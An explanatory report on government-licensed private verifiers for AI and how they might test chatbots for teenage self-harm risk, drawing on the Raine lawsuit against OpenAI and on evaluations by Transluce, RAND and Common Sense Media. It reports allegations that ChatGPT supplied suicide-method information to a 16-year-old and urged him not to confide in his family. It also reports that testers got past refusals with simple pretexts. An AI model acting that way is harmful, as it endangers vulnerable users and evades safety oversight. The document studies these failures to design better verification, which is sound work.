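# Independent Verification Organizations for AI, and what they could do about teenage self-harm

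## What an Independent Verification Organization is and where the idea came from

An Independent Verification Organization (IVO) is a private body, approved by a government, that assesses whether AI systems are acceptably safe. This arrangement falls between inspection by a public agency and self-regulation by industry. The idea's main promoter is Fathom, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, and two members of Congress named IVOs in a draft federal bill in June. California's law on IVOs, SB 813, followed on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

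Much of the debate concerns catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. But Fathom's *Approach*, the group's statement of what it does, puts self-harm and suicide risk first in its list of harms. There, independent verification would apply to ordinary chatbot conversations, including those with teenagers.

### How the model works

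First, a public authority decides what result it wants and issues an outcome standard, a rule that says how safe a product must be but lets its maker choose how to achieve it. The IVO idea grew out of *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), an academic article in which the authority can set either a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents. For a chatbot, the number might be a failure rate, the share of tested conversations in which the chatbot does something the standard forbids or fails to do something it requires.

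China already has numerical thresholds of this sort. Its rules for generative AI, as Hadfield and Clark describe them, require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit matters for self-harm because a chatbot that shut down every sad conversation would be no use to a teenager looking for help. The rules also set the size of the question banks, so they dictate more of the testing method than a pure outcome standard would.

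Next, the government licenses several expert bodies that are independent of the industry. In *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an explainer for Minnesota legislators, these bodies write the technical criteria for judging whether a product meets the outcomes the government has set, and must keep revising those criteria as the technology changes. Their methods can differ. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition, all checking that it works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's outputs, and one convenes jury-like panels of people to judge test cases. A government licenses whichever of the seven it believes can deliver the outcome.

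A company then decides whether to take part and, if it does, which IVO to hire. The IVO can then carry out either a controls audit or a behavioural test. In a controls audit, the verifier (here, any outside body that checks an AI system or its maker) examines the company's policies, records and procedures. For a chatbot's operator, the company that makes it available to users, the verifier might read the written protocol for users who mention suicide and check that staff follow it. In a behavioural test, the verifier uses the AI system itself and scores what the system does. It might write to the chatbot as a distressed fifteen-year-old would, over many conversations, and count the replies that break the standard.

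Fathom wants behavioural tests, and compares them to crash-testing a car and a controls audit to inspecting only the manufacturer's paperwork. The comparison is partly fair, because an operator can have an excellent protocol and a chatbot that doesn't follow it. But an update can change a chatbot after it passes a test, so the verifier also has to inspect the paperwork to find out how the company checks its updates.

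A company that passes gets a seal of approval to show customers, and usually some protection in court. Proponents now favour a rebuttable presumption, which means that the court assumes something, such as that a company took proper care, unless the other side proves otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the California bill, gives the wording of one. If an approved verifier had certified a model or application at the time of someone's injury, the court would presume that the developer had taken due care. The injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

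A family that sues a company for negligence over a chatbot already has to show that the company was careless, so a presumption that the family can rebut with evidence may not change the formal legal position much. The practical effect is probably larger, because the company can show the jury an official certificate, and the family then needs an expert who can explain why the test missed the fault.

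An IVO can withdraw certification from a product that no longer meets the standard, and the government can withdraw the licence of an IVO that loses its independence.

### Regulatory markets and Ball's proposal

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, set out the general idea of competing private regulators in a 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint, three years before ChatGPT. A much revised version appeared in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026.

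Hadfield and Clark see two failings in existing approaches. The first is a "technical deficit", meaning that legislatures and agencies cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones nearly as fast as AI develops. Governments usually respond by handing the details to industry standards bodies. This creates a "democratic deficit", because engineers whom voters cannot remove then decide questions of values, such as what counts as discrimination. A regulatory market is meant to fix both problems. Elected governments still choose the goals, private regulators compete to find ways of meeting them, and companies must buy the services of one of these regulators.

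In one of their worked examples, a government wants to stop people from using AI models to help make biological weapons, but nobody yet knows how to measure the risk. The government sets a date by which every developer of the most capable models must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts decides which testers to license. At first it applies the broad principle that a tester's work should warrant "high confidence" that a model would not help make such weapons. More exact measures come later, as the panel learns. An outcome standard can therefore begin as an expert judgement, which makes the scheme easier to start but the early licences harder to contest or defend.

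In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) made one large change to the design by making participation voluntary and rewarding companies that joined. A government commission licenses private bodies, which publish standards, and developers who opt in undergo yearly audits against those standards. Certified developers are completely protected from tort claims (lawsuits in which injured people seek compensation) over harm that arises when others misuse their systems. A developer loses this protection, called a safe harbour, if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball also suggested weaker versions, including a rebuttable presumption in place of the safe harbour, but conceded that some companies might then have too little reason to join.

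Ball argues for the reward partly because he thinks tort law is a poor way to govern AI. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards, he argues, and would base them on the particular facts of whichever cases came first. Ball also compares AI to the telephone and the electricity grid. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the swindler used a phone.

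That comparison doesn't fit self-harm well, because it concerns a customer who uses a tool to injure somebody else, whereas a teenager who receives dangerous replies from a chatbot is both the customer and the victim. Ball would leave a power company liable when its own badly maintained line starts a fire, and a grieving family could reasonably say that a chatbot's replies are more like the faulty line than the swindler. Ball's paper does not settle which of the two such a case more closely resembles.

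The two proposals also differ on who sets the standards. Hadfield and Clark would have the government define "safe enough", while Ball would have the private bodies write the standards and the commission mainly judge whether they are competent to do so, though government targets might be added later. Fathom's present model combines Ball's voluntary entry, at least for harms such as self-harm, with Hadfield and Clark's government-set outcomes.

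### Fathom

Fathom launched in July 2024 with $25 million, according to its launch announcement (Fathom, 2024). Its co-founders include Andrew Freedman, now chief executive, and Bri Treece, now president, who was previously chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit (CSIS, *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*). In January 2025, Fathom made Ball one of its first fellows, assigned to work on private governance (Fathom, 2025). Ball's paper came out three months later, with a note that the views were the author's own.

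Freedman, in *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, describes how Fathom reached its proposal. It looked for cases in which private bodies had governed a new technology well, and found the American railways, which created standard time zones in 1883, and the engineers who have maintained the internet's protocols since 1986. It then added ideas from regulatory markets and tort law. Fathom's advisers liked tort law because it already covers physical injury and because every state has it, so one state's definition of proper care could influence the others. Fathom proposed the multistakeholder regulatory organization, or MRO, which a state would license to audit and certify AI companies. By October 2025, when Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported Fathom's plans, the name had changed to independent verification organization.

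Freedman overstates what the historical examples show. Every railway gained from standard time and none could profit by keeping time badly, but a company seeking a safety certificate may well profit from a weak test. Freedman also cites polling in which 65 percent of voters would trust a public-private coalition to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50 percent for the companies and 45 percent for the federal government. But the coalition in that question included AI companies, and an IVO is supposed to be independent of them.

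Fathom says that philanthropists, whom it does not name, fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI developers and the large technology companies. It lobbies for laws that create IVOs. When it announced the passage of SB 813, Fathom (2026) said it had sponsored the bill, which in California means it was the outside group behind it. It has also welcomed the Virginia and Connecticut measures, and it backs the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would license competing verifiers for catastrophic risk. In October 2026 it recruited former governors and national security officials to an Executive Council to make the case for IVOs (Fathom, 2026).

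Two facts affect how much weight the proponents' agreement deserves. Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* shows that Hadfield is now a senior adviser to the organisation, so the theorists and the lobbyists overlap. And in April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee said that Fathom hoped to become an MRO itself, and that it thought it was one of only a handful of organisations that could qualify. The proposal also has supporters outside this group, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the open letter for SB 813 in Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025).

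Fathom would make verification compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic and voluntary for harm to persons and property. It expects companies to volunteer because verification would bring market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. Teenage self-harm falls in the voluntary category, so an operator that expected its chatbot to fail could choose not to seek verification.

### The argument for competing verifiers

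The proponents first argue that governments cannot do this job alone. AI systems change faster than legislatures write rules, and few agencies employ people who can test them. Hadfield and Clark think hiring more engineers would help only to a limited extent, because public bodies lack the incentives and tolerance for risk needed to invent new testing technology. They admit that a government would still need its own experts to oversee the private ones.

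Hadfield and Clark also argue that companies should not grade themselves. They object to managers and boards deciding how good the results have to be, but not to the methods that developers use in-house, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. They also mention attempts to stop models from persuading people to harm themselves. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* found that safety claims for AI still relied entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors whom the companies had selected. An IVO system would address the self-grading, but each company would still choose its IVO, though from a list that the government controls.

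The third claim, that competition produces better tests, is the most distinctive. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* summarises a February 2026 workshop in Paris, where participants pointed out that a typical evaluation tries a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over hundreds of turns of conversation. Fathom expects rival verifiers to close such gaps in a "race to the top". It is unclear who would pay them to do so. According to the same summary, demand from industry is still weak and investors are hesitant.

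Hadfield and Clark also describe competition more narrowly than Fathom does. They write that private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve public goals, because the licence sets the required level for all of them. Their first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), made the same point. On this account, a verifier with a better test of long conversations gains customers only if the test is also cheaper, or if the government notices that rivals' tests are missing something and threatens their licences.

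### Shopping for a lenient verifier

The main theoretical objection is that verifiers competing for operators' business have a reason to be lenient. Operators want a certificate at a low price and with little risk of failing, while the people who would want the strictest test, such as the parents of teenage users, are not the verifier's customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of "a race to the bottom" for this reason. It added that a legal shield makes the problem worse, since a certified company has less reason to keep looking for faults. The committee also considered the case of a chatbot that encouraged suicide. Under the near-total immunity in the bill's original text, certification would have restricted the family's right to sue. The bill's author agreed to replace that immunity with the rebuttable presumption.

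Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might collude with their clients to cheat on the government's goals. They say the government must therefore measure the results each verifier achieves and suspend or revoke the licences of those that skimp. They think this would be easier than policing the companies directly, because an agency would oversee perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of a thousand firms, and because each verifier has a motive to expose a rival's cheating.

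Ball adds a collective penalty. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every company that the verifier certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid a verifier with a reputation for being lax. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument, and intends it to be blunt so that the commission uses it only for serious misconduct. But the more clients a lax verifier has attracted, the more companies would lose protection at once, and the harder it becomes for the commission to revoke the licence.

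The reply is logical but hard to put into practice. Hadfield and Clark give two warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies judged the safety of investments with no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the work. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes a government powerful enough to make every AI company work with a regulator. A voluntary scheme does not give the government that power. Paying verifiers differently might make them less inclined to be lenient, but the government would still need a way to judge whether their tests were any good.

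### Why self-harm is a hard test

A government can police a verifier by its results only if it can see them. It can count self-driving car crashes, but self-harm is harder to count. Deaths are rare, nonfatal injuries are far more common but mostly stay private, and both have many causes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million teenage users, ten of whom would die by suicide in a year whatever the chatbot did, and that a fault missed by a lax verifier raises the number to twelve. Chance alone would move a yearly count of ten up or down by about three, so nobody could detect the fault from the totals. It would also be hard to tell from individual cases whether the chatbot contributed. The conversations are in a private account, often unknown to the family, and a young person in crisis may also be living with depression, bullying or trouble at home, so even a full transcript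 may leave the chatbot's part in dispute. A government would have to base its standard on what the chatbot says in a test, which it can observe, and trust that better replies there mean fewer teenagers harmed.

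## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: the failures alleged and what is known about teenagers at risk

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. For about seven months he had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, first for homework and later as a confidant. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. A law requiring child-safety audits of chatbots is named after him.

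The fullest public account of the conversations is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. It quotes Adam's messages and ChatGPT's replies at length, but the lawyers chose the quotations, and their claims about OpenAI's conduct are allegations.

### What his parents allege

Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, asking about geometry, chemistry and the driving rules for teenagers. By late autumn he was writing about anxiety and emptiness, and by December about suicide. His parents allege that over the next four months ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods and advised him against confiding in his mother. They say he told it about several suicide attempts in March and early April, and that it replied with sympathy and suggestions that he get help, but never ended a conversation or brought in another person. They also allege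 that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

The Raines also blame decisions made inside OpenAI. They allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google announcement by a day, and that months of planned safety testing shrank to a week. They also say OpenAI twice loosened its written rules for the model. Until May 2024, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. New rules that month required it to stay in the conversation and give the user space to feel heard, while not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked only for extra care. Based on these claims, the family's lawyers now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, after earlier alleging reckless indifference. The change could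 raise the damages, Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI first responded by expressing sadness at Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use, which required a parent's consent for users under 18. It also said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

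Parts of this agree with the complaint. The Raines' lawyers describe replies that included crisis resources, and they quote a message in which Adam said his suicidal thoughts began at about age 11. But a hundred referrals to a helpline are consistent with the family's case, because the family alleges that the referrals and the dangerous information came in the same conversations. A verifier that checked only whether a reply mentioned the helpline would have passed many of those replies.

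In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought the Raines' suit together with 11 others against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a judge took charge. OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge and had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. Eight state attorneys general also filed their own suits against the company on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

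A central dispute in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to show that the design was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. The answer would also affect how much an IVO's certificate could help OpenAI in court. A presumption of due care would help against a negligence claim, but much less against a strict liability claim, where care is not the main issue.

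### The Character.AI cases

The first of these lawsuits concerned Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, some fictional and some modelled on celebrities. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with one of these chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She mainly alleged that the chatbot simulated a romantic and sexual relationship with her son and drew him away from his family, whereas the Raine complaint centres on the allegation that ChatGPT supplied information about suicide methods. Five more families had sued by November 2025, according to the petition that San Francisco Superior Court later granted.

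In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

### Five kinds of failure

The Raine complaint describes five kinds of failure that a verifier could look for. The plainest is that a chatbot supplies harmful content. The Raines allege that ChatGPT did so repeatedly, and that a simple pretext got past its first refusals. A tester can find this fault before release by asking for such content, but the form of the test matters a great deal. According to the family's lawyers, OpenAI's published results show that GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at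 a time. In August 2025 OpenAI published results from dialogues of several turns, in which the same model scored 73.5 percent. The two tests used different conversations, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, a verifier that had relied on the first test would have certified a model that did badly on the second.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged this on the day the Raines sued, writing that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, gave a US Senate subcommittee one explanation on behalf of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates children's media: as the conversation grows, it pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. A verifier can run long simulated conversations before release, which would probably catch the worst of the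 problem but would not reproduce Adam's use. His parents allege that he and ChatGPT came to exchange more than 650 messages a day, and that the chatbot stored personal details from one conversation to use in the next. A verifier could find out how a model behaves after months of such use only by monitoring real accounts.

The third failure is to detect a risk and do nothing about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and the weekly number of flagged messages rose from two or three in December to over 20 by April. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT stop, because it would refuse a request for copyrighted text. They also allege that the same system gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero. That would be a failure of detection,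 which needs a different remedy. A controls audit before release could find the failure to act, because the verifier can check whether there is a written procedure for responding to flags. Somebody has to check the detector against real conversations to learn whether it misses users in danger.

Adam's parents also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family. They say it advised him to hold back for now when he was considering opening up to his mother, and urged him not to leave a sign that he hoped someone would notice. Before a chatbot is released, a tester can pose as a teenager wondering whether to tell a parent. Scoring the reply takes some judgement because a few teenagers are at risk from their parents, so a sensible standard might require the chatbot to encourage contact with some trusted adult. A test on a new account could miss the fault if it appears only after the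 chatbot has built up a history with the user.

The last alleged failure is that ChatGPT did not treat Adam as a minor, although his parents say its memory included his age, 16. A check before release could establish whether the chatbot behaves any differently when a user's age is in its memory. It could also measure how accurately the system guesses volunteers' ages. Teenagers who lie about their age are unlikely to volunteer, so measuring the error rate in ordinary use requires monitoring.

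The date of a check also matters. If the complaint is right about the written rules, a verifier that examined GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 would have seen the first change but missed the second, in February 2025. The lawyers say that messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold after the second change. That timing proves little by itself, since Adam's condition was getting worse anyway. It is also unclear whether the old rule of flat refusal was safer for everyone. But when a company changes its rules on suicide, the product should be verified again.

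### How many teenagers are at risk

Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for company vary widely depending on the question asked. Torney cited a nationally representative poll by Common Sense Media, published in July 2025, in which 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion and over half did so regularly. The 72 percent includes teenagers who tried one only once, and those who used one out of curiosity or for entertainment.

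Far fewer young people report using chatbots for emotional support. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 and found that about 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 12 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. Roughly one in eight is therefore the better figure for the group that matters most here, which is still millions of young people in the United States.

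In another Common Sense Media survey that Torney cited, seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots, but only 37 percent of those teenagers' parents knew that they did.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The petition in the San Francisco cases, citing OpenAI's numbers, puts American weekly users at 67.7 million in August 2025. If Americans matched the worldwide share, about 100,000 of them would have such conversations each week.

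These figures cover all ages, and OpenAI did not give a separate one for teenagers. They come from the company's own automated classifiers, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT put anyone at risk, since any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis. Suicidal thoughts are common among young people with or without chatbots. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20 percent of high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year.

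Acting on detected risk is hard because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI documentation that puts its moderation tool's accuracy on self-harm content at up to 99.8 percent. If that meant a false alarm for 0.2 percent of the users who were not at risk each week, there would be about 1.6 million false alarms, more than the 1.2 million real cases. A company can easily show a helpline to everyone flagged, but it can't call the police or the parents of all of them. It therefore needs a second stage, probably with human reviewers, and a verifier would have to judge whether that stage works.

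### The dispute over causation

The transcripts record what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it, and what information it already had about Adam, but they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot. California law doesn't require proof of that. A jury asks whether the defendant's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be several such factors. The Raines could therefore win even if their son's earlier suicidal thoughts also contributed. A verdict for them wouldn't show how often chatbots contribute to suicides, because people whom a chatbot helped or didn't affect have no reason to sue.

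The plaintiffs' petition claims more broadly that chatbots can cause psychosis in "unsuspecting users." Doctors have published case reports of patients whose delusions developed during heavy chatbot use. These reports help doctors spot a possible danger early, and in some of them the chatbot's replies plainly reinforced the delusion. But they have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the chatbot made the patients ill or they were already becoming ill and talked to a chatbot about it.

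Population data could in principle provide better evidence, though national death rates would not show a small effect. A useful study would follow similar teenagers who used chatbots to different degrees. Even then, lonely and depressed teenagers may use chatbots more than others do, which would produce a correlation between use and self-harm even if the chatbots did no harm.

Some users say that chatbots helped them. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty (3 percent) reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, about 93 percent of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot found it helpful. Both findings are self-reported, and neither study had a control group. The Replika study also couldn't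 include anyone who had died. Users can find a reply helpful even when it is dangerous, which is close to what the Raines allege.

The evidence therefore suggests that chatbots may have contributed to some deaths and may have prevented others, but nobody yet knows which number is larger. For some purposes a verifier does not need to know, since no one argues that a chatbot should give a 16-year-old information about suicide methods. The uncertainty matters more for rules on when a chatbot should end a conversation, because a strict rule could do more harm than good if talking to the chatbot helps many distressed teenagers.

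### Safeguards added after the deaths

Character.AI made the most drastic change. It first added a pop-up that pointed users to a crisis line, and then a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversation with its characters by 25 November. The ban protects only teenagers whose age the company gets right, so its effectiveness depends almost entirely on the company's age checks.

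OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT and added protections for them. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link accounts, set hours of use and receive a warning if the system and its human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The company also began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before replying. In January 2026 it began rolling out a system that estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings. These measures address at least four of the five failures.

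In October 2025 OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the previous version, and that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations. OpenAI designed and graded these tests itself, and outsiders might want to repeat them, given Meta's record. Common Sense Media tested Meta's chatbot from accounts registered to teenagers and found that only about one in five conversations with clear self-harm content led to an appropriate crisis response. Meta said repeatedly that it had fixed the problems, according to Torney, but in September 2025 testers could still draw harmful replies from the chatbot.

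California law now requires operators of companion chatbots to keep and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) explains. A companion chatbot is one that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as 988, which anyone in the United States can call or text. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of referrals they made each year, which will give the public its first regular count from more than one company.

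One of the newest lawsuits concerns a death that occurred after OpenAI had made most of its changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents his family, announced the suit in October. The family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If so, the new safeguards either failed to detect that a minor was in danger or detected it but did not lead to enough action. Parental controls would have depended on his parents seeing a reason to turn them on, and his father told reporters, "We were not worried."

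## Fathom and Transluce's workshop: how a verifier would test a chatbot for self-harm

Fathom has already had experts act out a verification. *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes the one-day role-play, held with the technical team of Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. The participants came from fields including machine learning, tort law, philosophy and mental health. They modelled the verification process and then discussed two cases: an AI system that writes code with security flaws, and one that produces material encouraging self-harm.

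The self-harm case is the harder to verify. A tester can attack code to see whether the attack works, but can't show a dangerous reply to a teenager at risk to see whether it does harm. Clinicians have to judge the reply instead, so their judgement matters at nearly every stage.

Fathom's article *IVOs in Action* applies the group's usual case for IVOs to self-harm and teenage suicide. Someone would then have to decide how to question the chatbot and how many bad answers to allow.

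Several groups have made those decisions for their own tests, and a verifier could assemble a full procedure from their work, whatever the workshop's participants decided. The largest of these tests came from Transluce, which in August 2026 published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from eight developers. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newest models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in 2 to 36 percent of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for older models such as GPT-4o. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note.

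### Deciding what counts as a failure

A government's outcome standard might forbid a chatbot to encourage self-harm. Careful readers could disagree about whether a given reply breaks that rule, so the verifier has to replace it with a list of things that a reply either does or doesn't do. The list would prohibit some things, such as giving information about methods or advising the user to keep a plan from their family, and require others, such as giving the number of a crisis line or encouraging the user to talk to a trusted adult.

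Clinicians should help write the list. Transluce defined 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. Clinicians understand well how half of the behaviours affect people in crisis. The other half are less clear-cut, and include helping with fiction about suicide when the details suggest that the user is writing about themselves. A verifier should probably fail products only on the well-understood behaviours and report the rest, because a company that lost its certificate over a disputed behaviour would have good grounds to appeal.

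The list also has to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. Ryan McBain of RAND, a research institute, and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, they asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk that a direct answer to each could help someone harm themselves. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025) reports that the chatbots generally did well at the two ends of the five-level risk scale.

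The chatbots did worse on questions between the highest and lowest risk levels. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions, one level below the top, 78 percent of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Yet it tended not to directly answer questions about getting help, including a low-risk one about online resources. A single refusal rate would have hidden both faults, because they partly cancel out.

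A verifier should also score each behaviour in a reply separately. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the Transluce evaluation, describes replies that urge the user to seek support but also supply the harmful material the user asked for. This is some progress, because older systems were more likely to supply such material with no safety message. But a reply that supplies harmful material should fail, whatever else it contains.

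### Building the simulated teenagers

Running these tests on teenagers in crisis would be unethical, so a researcher or a language model has to play the teenager. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT using three invented teenagers, one concerned with self-harm and suicide, one with eating disorders and one with drugs and alcohol. More than half of ChatGPT's responses to 1,200 prompts were harmful, according to Commbox's *Fake friend*, a summary of the group's report. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that the researchers easily got past refusals with a simple pretext, but that the chatbot frequently gave helpful information such as a crisis hotline.

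That test shows what a persistent teenager could obtain, but not how often ordinary teenagers receive harmful replies. It used too few characters for that, only three, and the researchers were trying to elicit harmful replies.

Larger tests have a language model play the user, so they can try many more characters. Transluce used 157. Clinicians wrote the characters for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. These characters differ in how much danger they are in and how openly they talk about it. A verifier of a teenage product would need at least four levels of risk: no risk, passing thoughts of death, a plan, and immediate danger. The characters at no risk test whether the chatbot overreacts. One might be a pupil writing an essay on suicide prevention, and the chatbot should just help with the essay.

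Some characters should hide how they feel. Most people who die by suicide deny any intent when asked, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*, so a test made up of open disclosures covers only the easier cases. A standard can require a chatbot not to give out dangerous information just because the user says they are fine, though it can't reasonably require the chatbot to detect what trained clinicians miss.

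Simulated people are also too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total scores on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. The real people's answers varied roughly two to four times as much as those of patients played by GPT-4o. A chatbot could therefore do well with hundreds of typical depressed teenagers and still fail an unusual one.

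Transluce tried to make its characters more lifelike with help from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the two companies scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. For a product aimed at teenagers, the verifier would want patterns from teenagers' accounts in particular.

### Testing the product that teenagers use

Most evaluators test a model through its API, which lets other software connect directly to the model. A program can run thousands of conversations this way, but they bypass the app's memory, age settings and parental alerts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial thinking, notes that researchers almost never test the ordinary chat interfaces. The audit compared API and chat interface responses in 20-turn conversations.

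Transluce also compared the consumer app with the API, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that models were not generally safer in the app, apart from the banners that point users to help. The cheaper API test may therefore be a fair guide to what the model writes, but it can't check the safeguards around the model, which a product for teenagers depends on heavily.

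Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested some of these safeguards on real accounts. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. The testers used accounts with stated ages and normally left memory on, as it would be for most teenagers.

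Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and held conversations of up to an hour, all with explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parental alert arrived. OpenAI later told the institute that alerts start to work only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some, but not all, of the test accounts had been linked that long.

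In the institute's wider testing, four alerts arrived, on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but four alerts are little evidence. A verifier could test it by preparing accounts with months of homework questions and then having each simulated teenager disclose a crisis for the first time.

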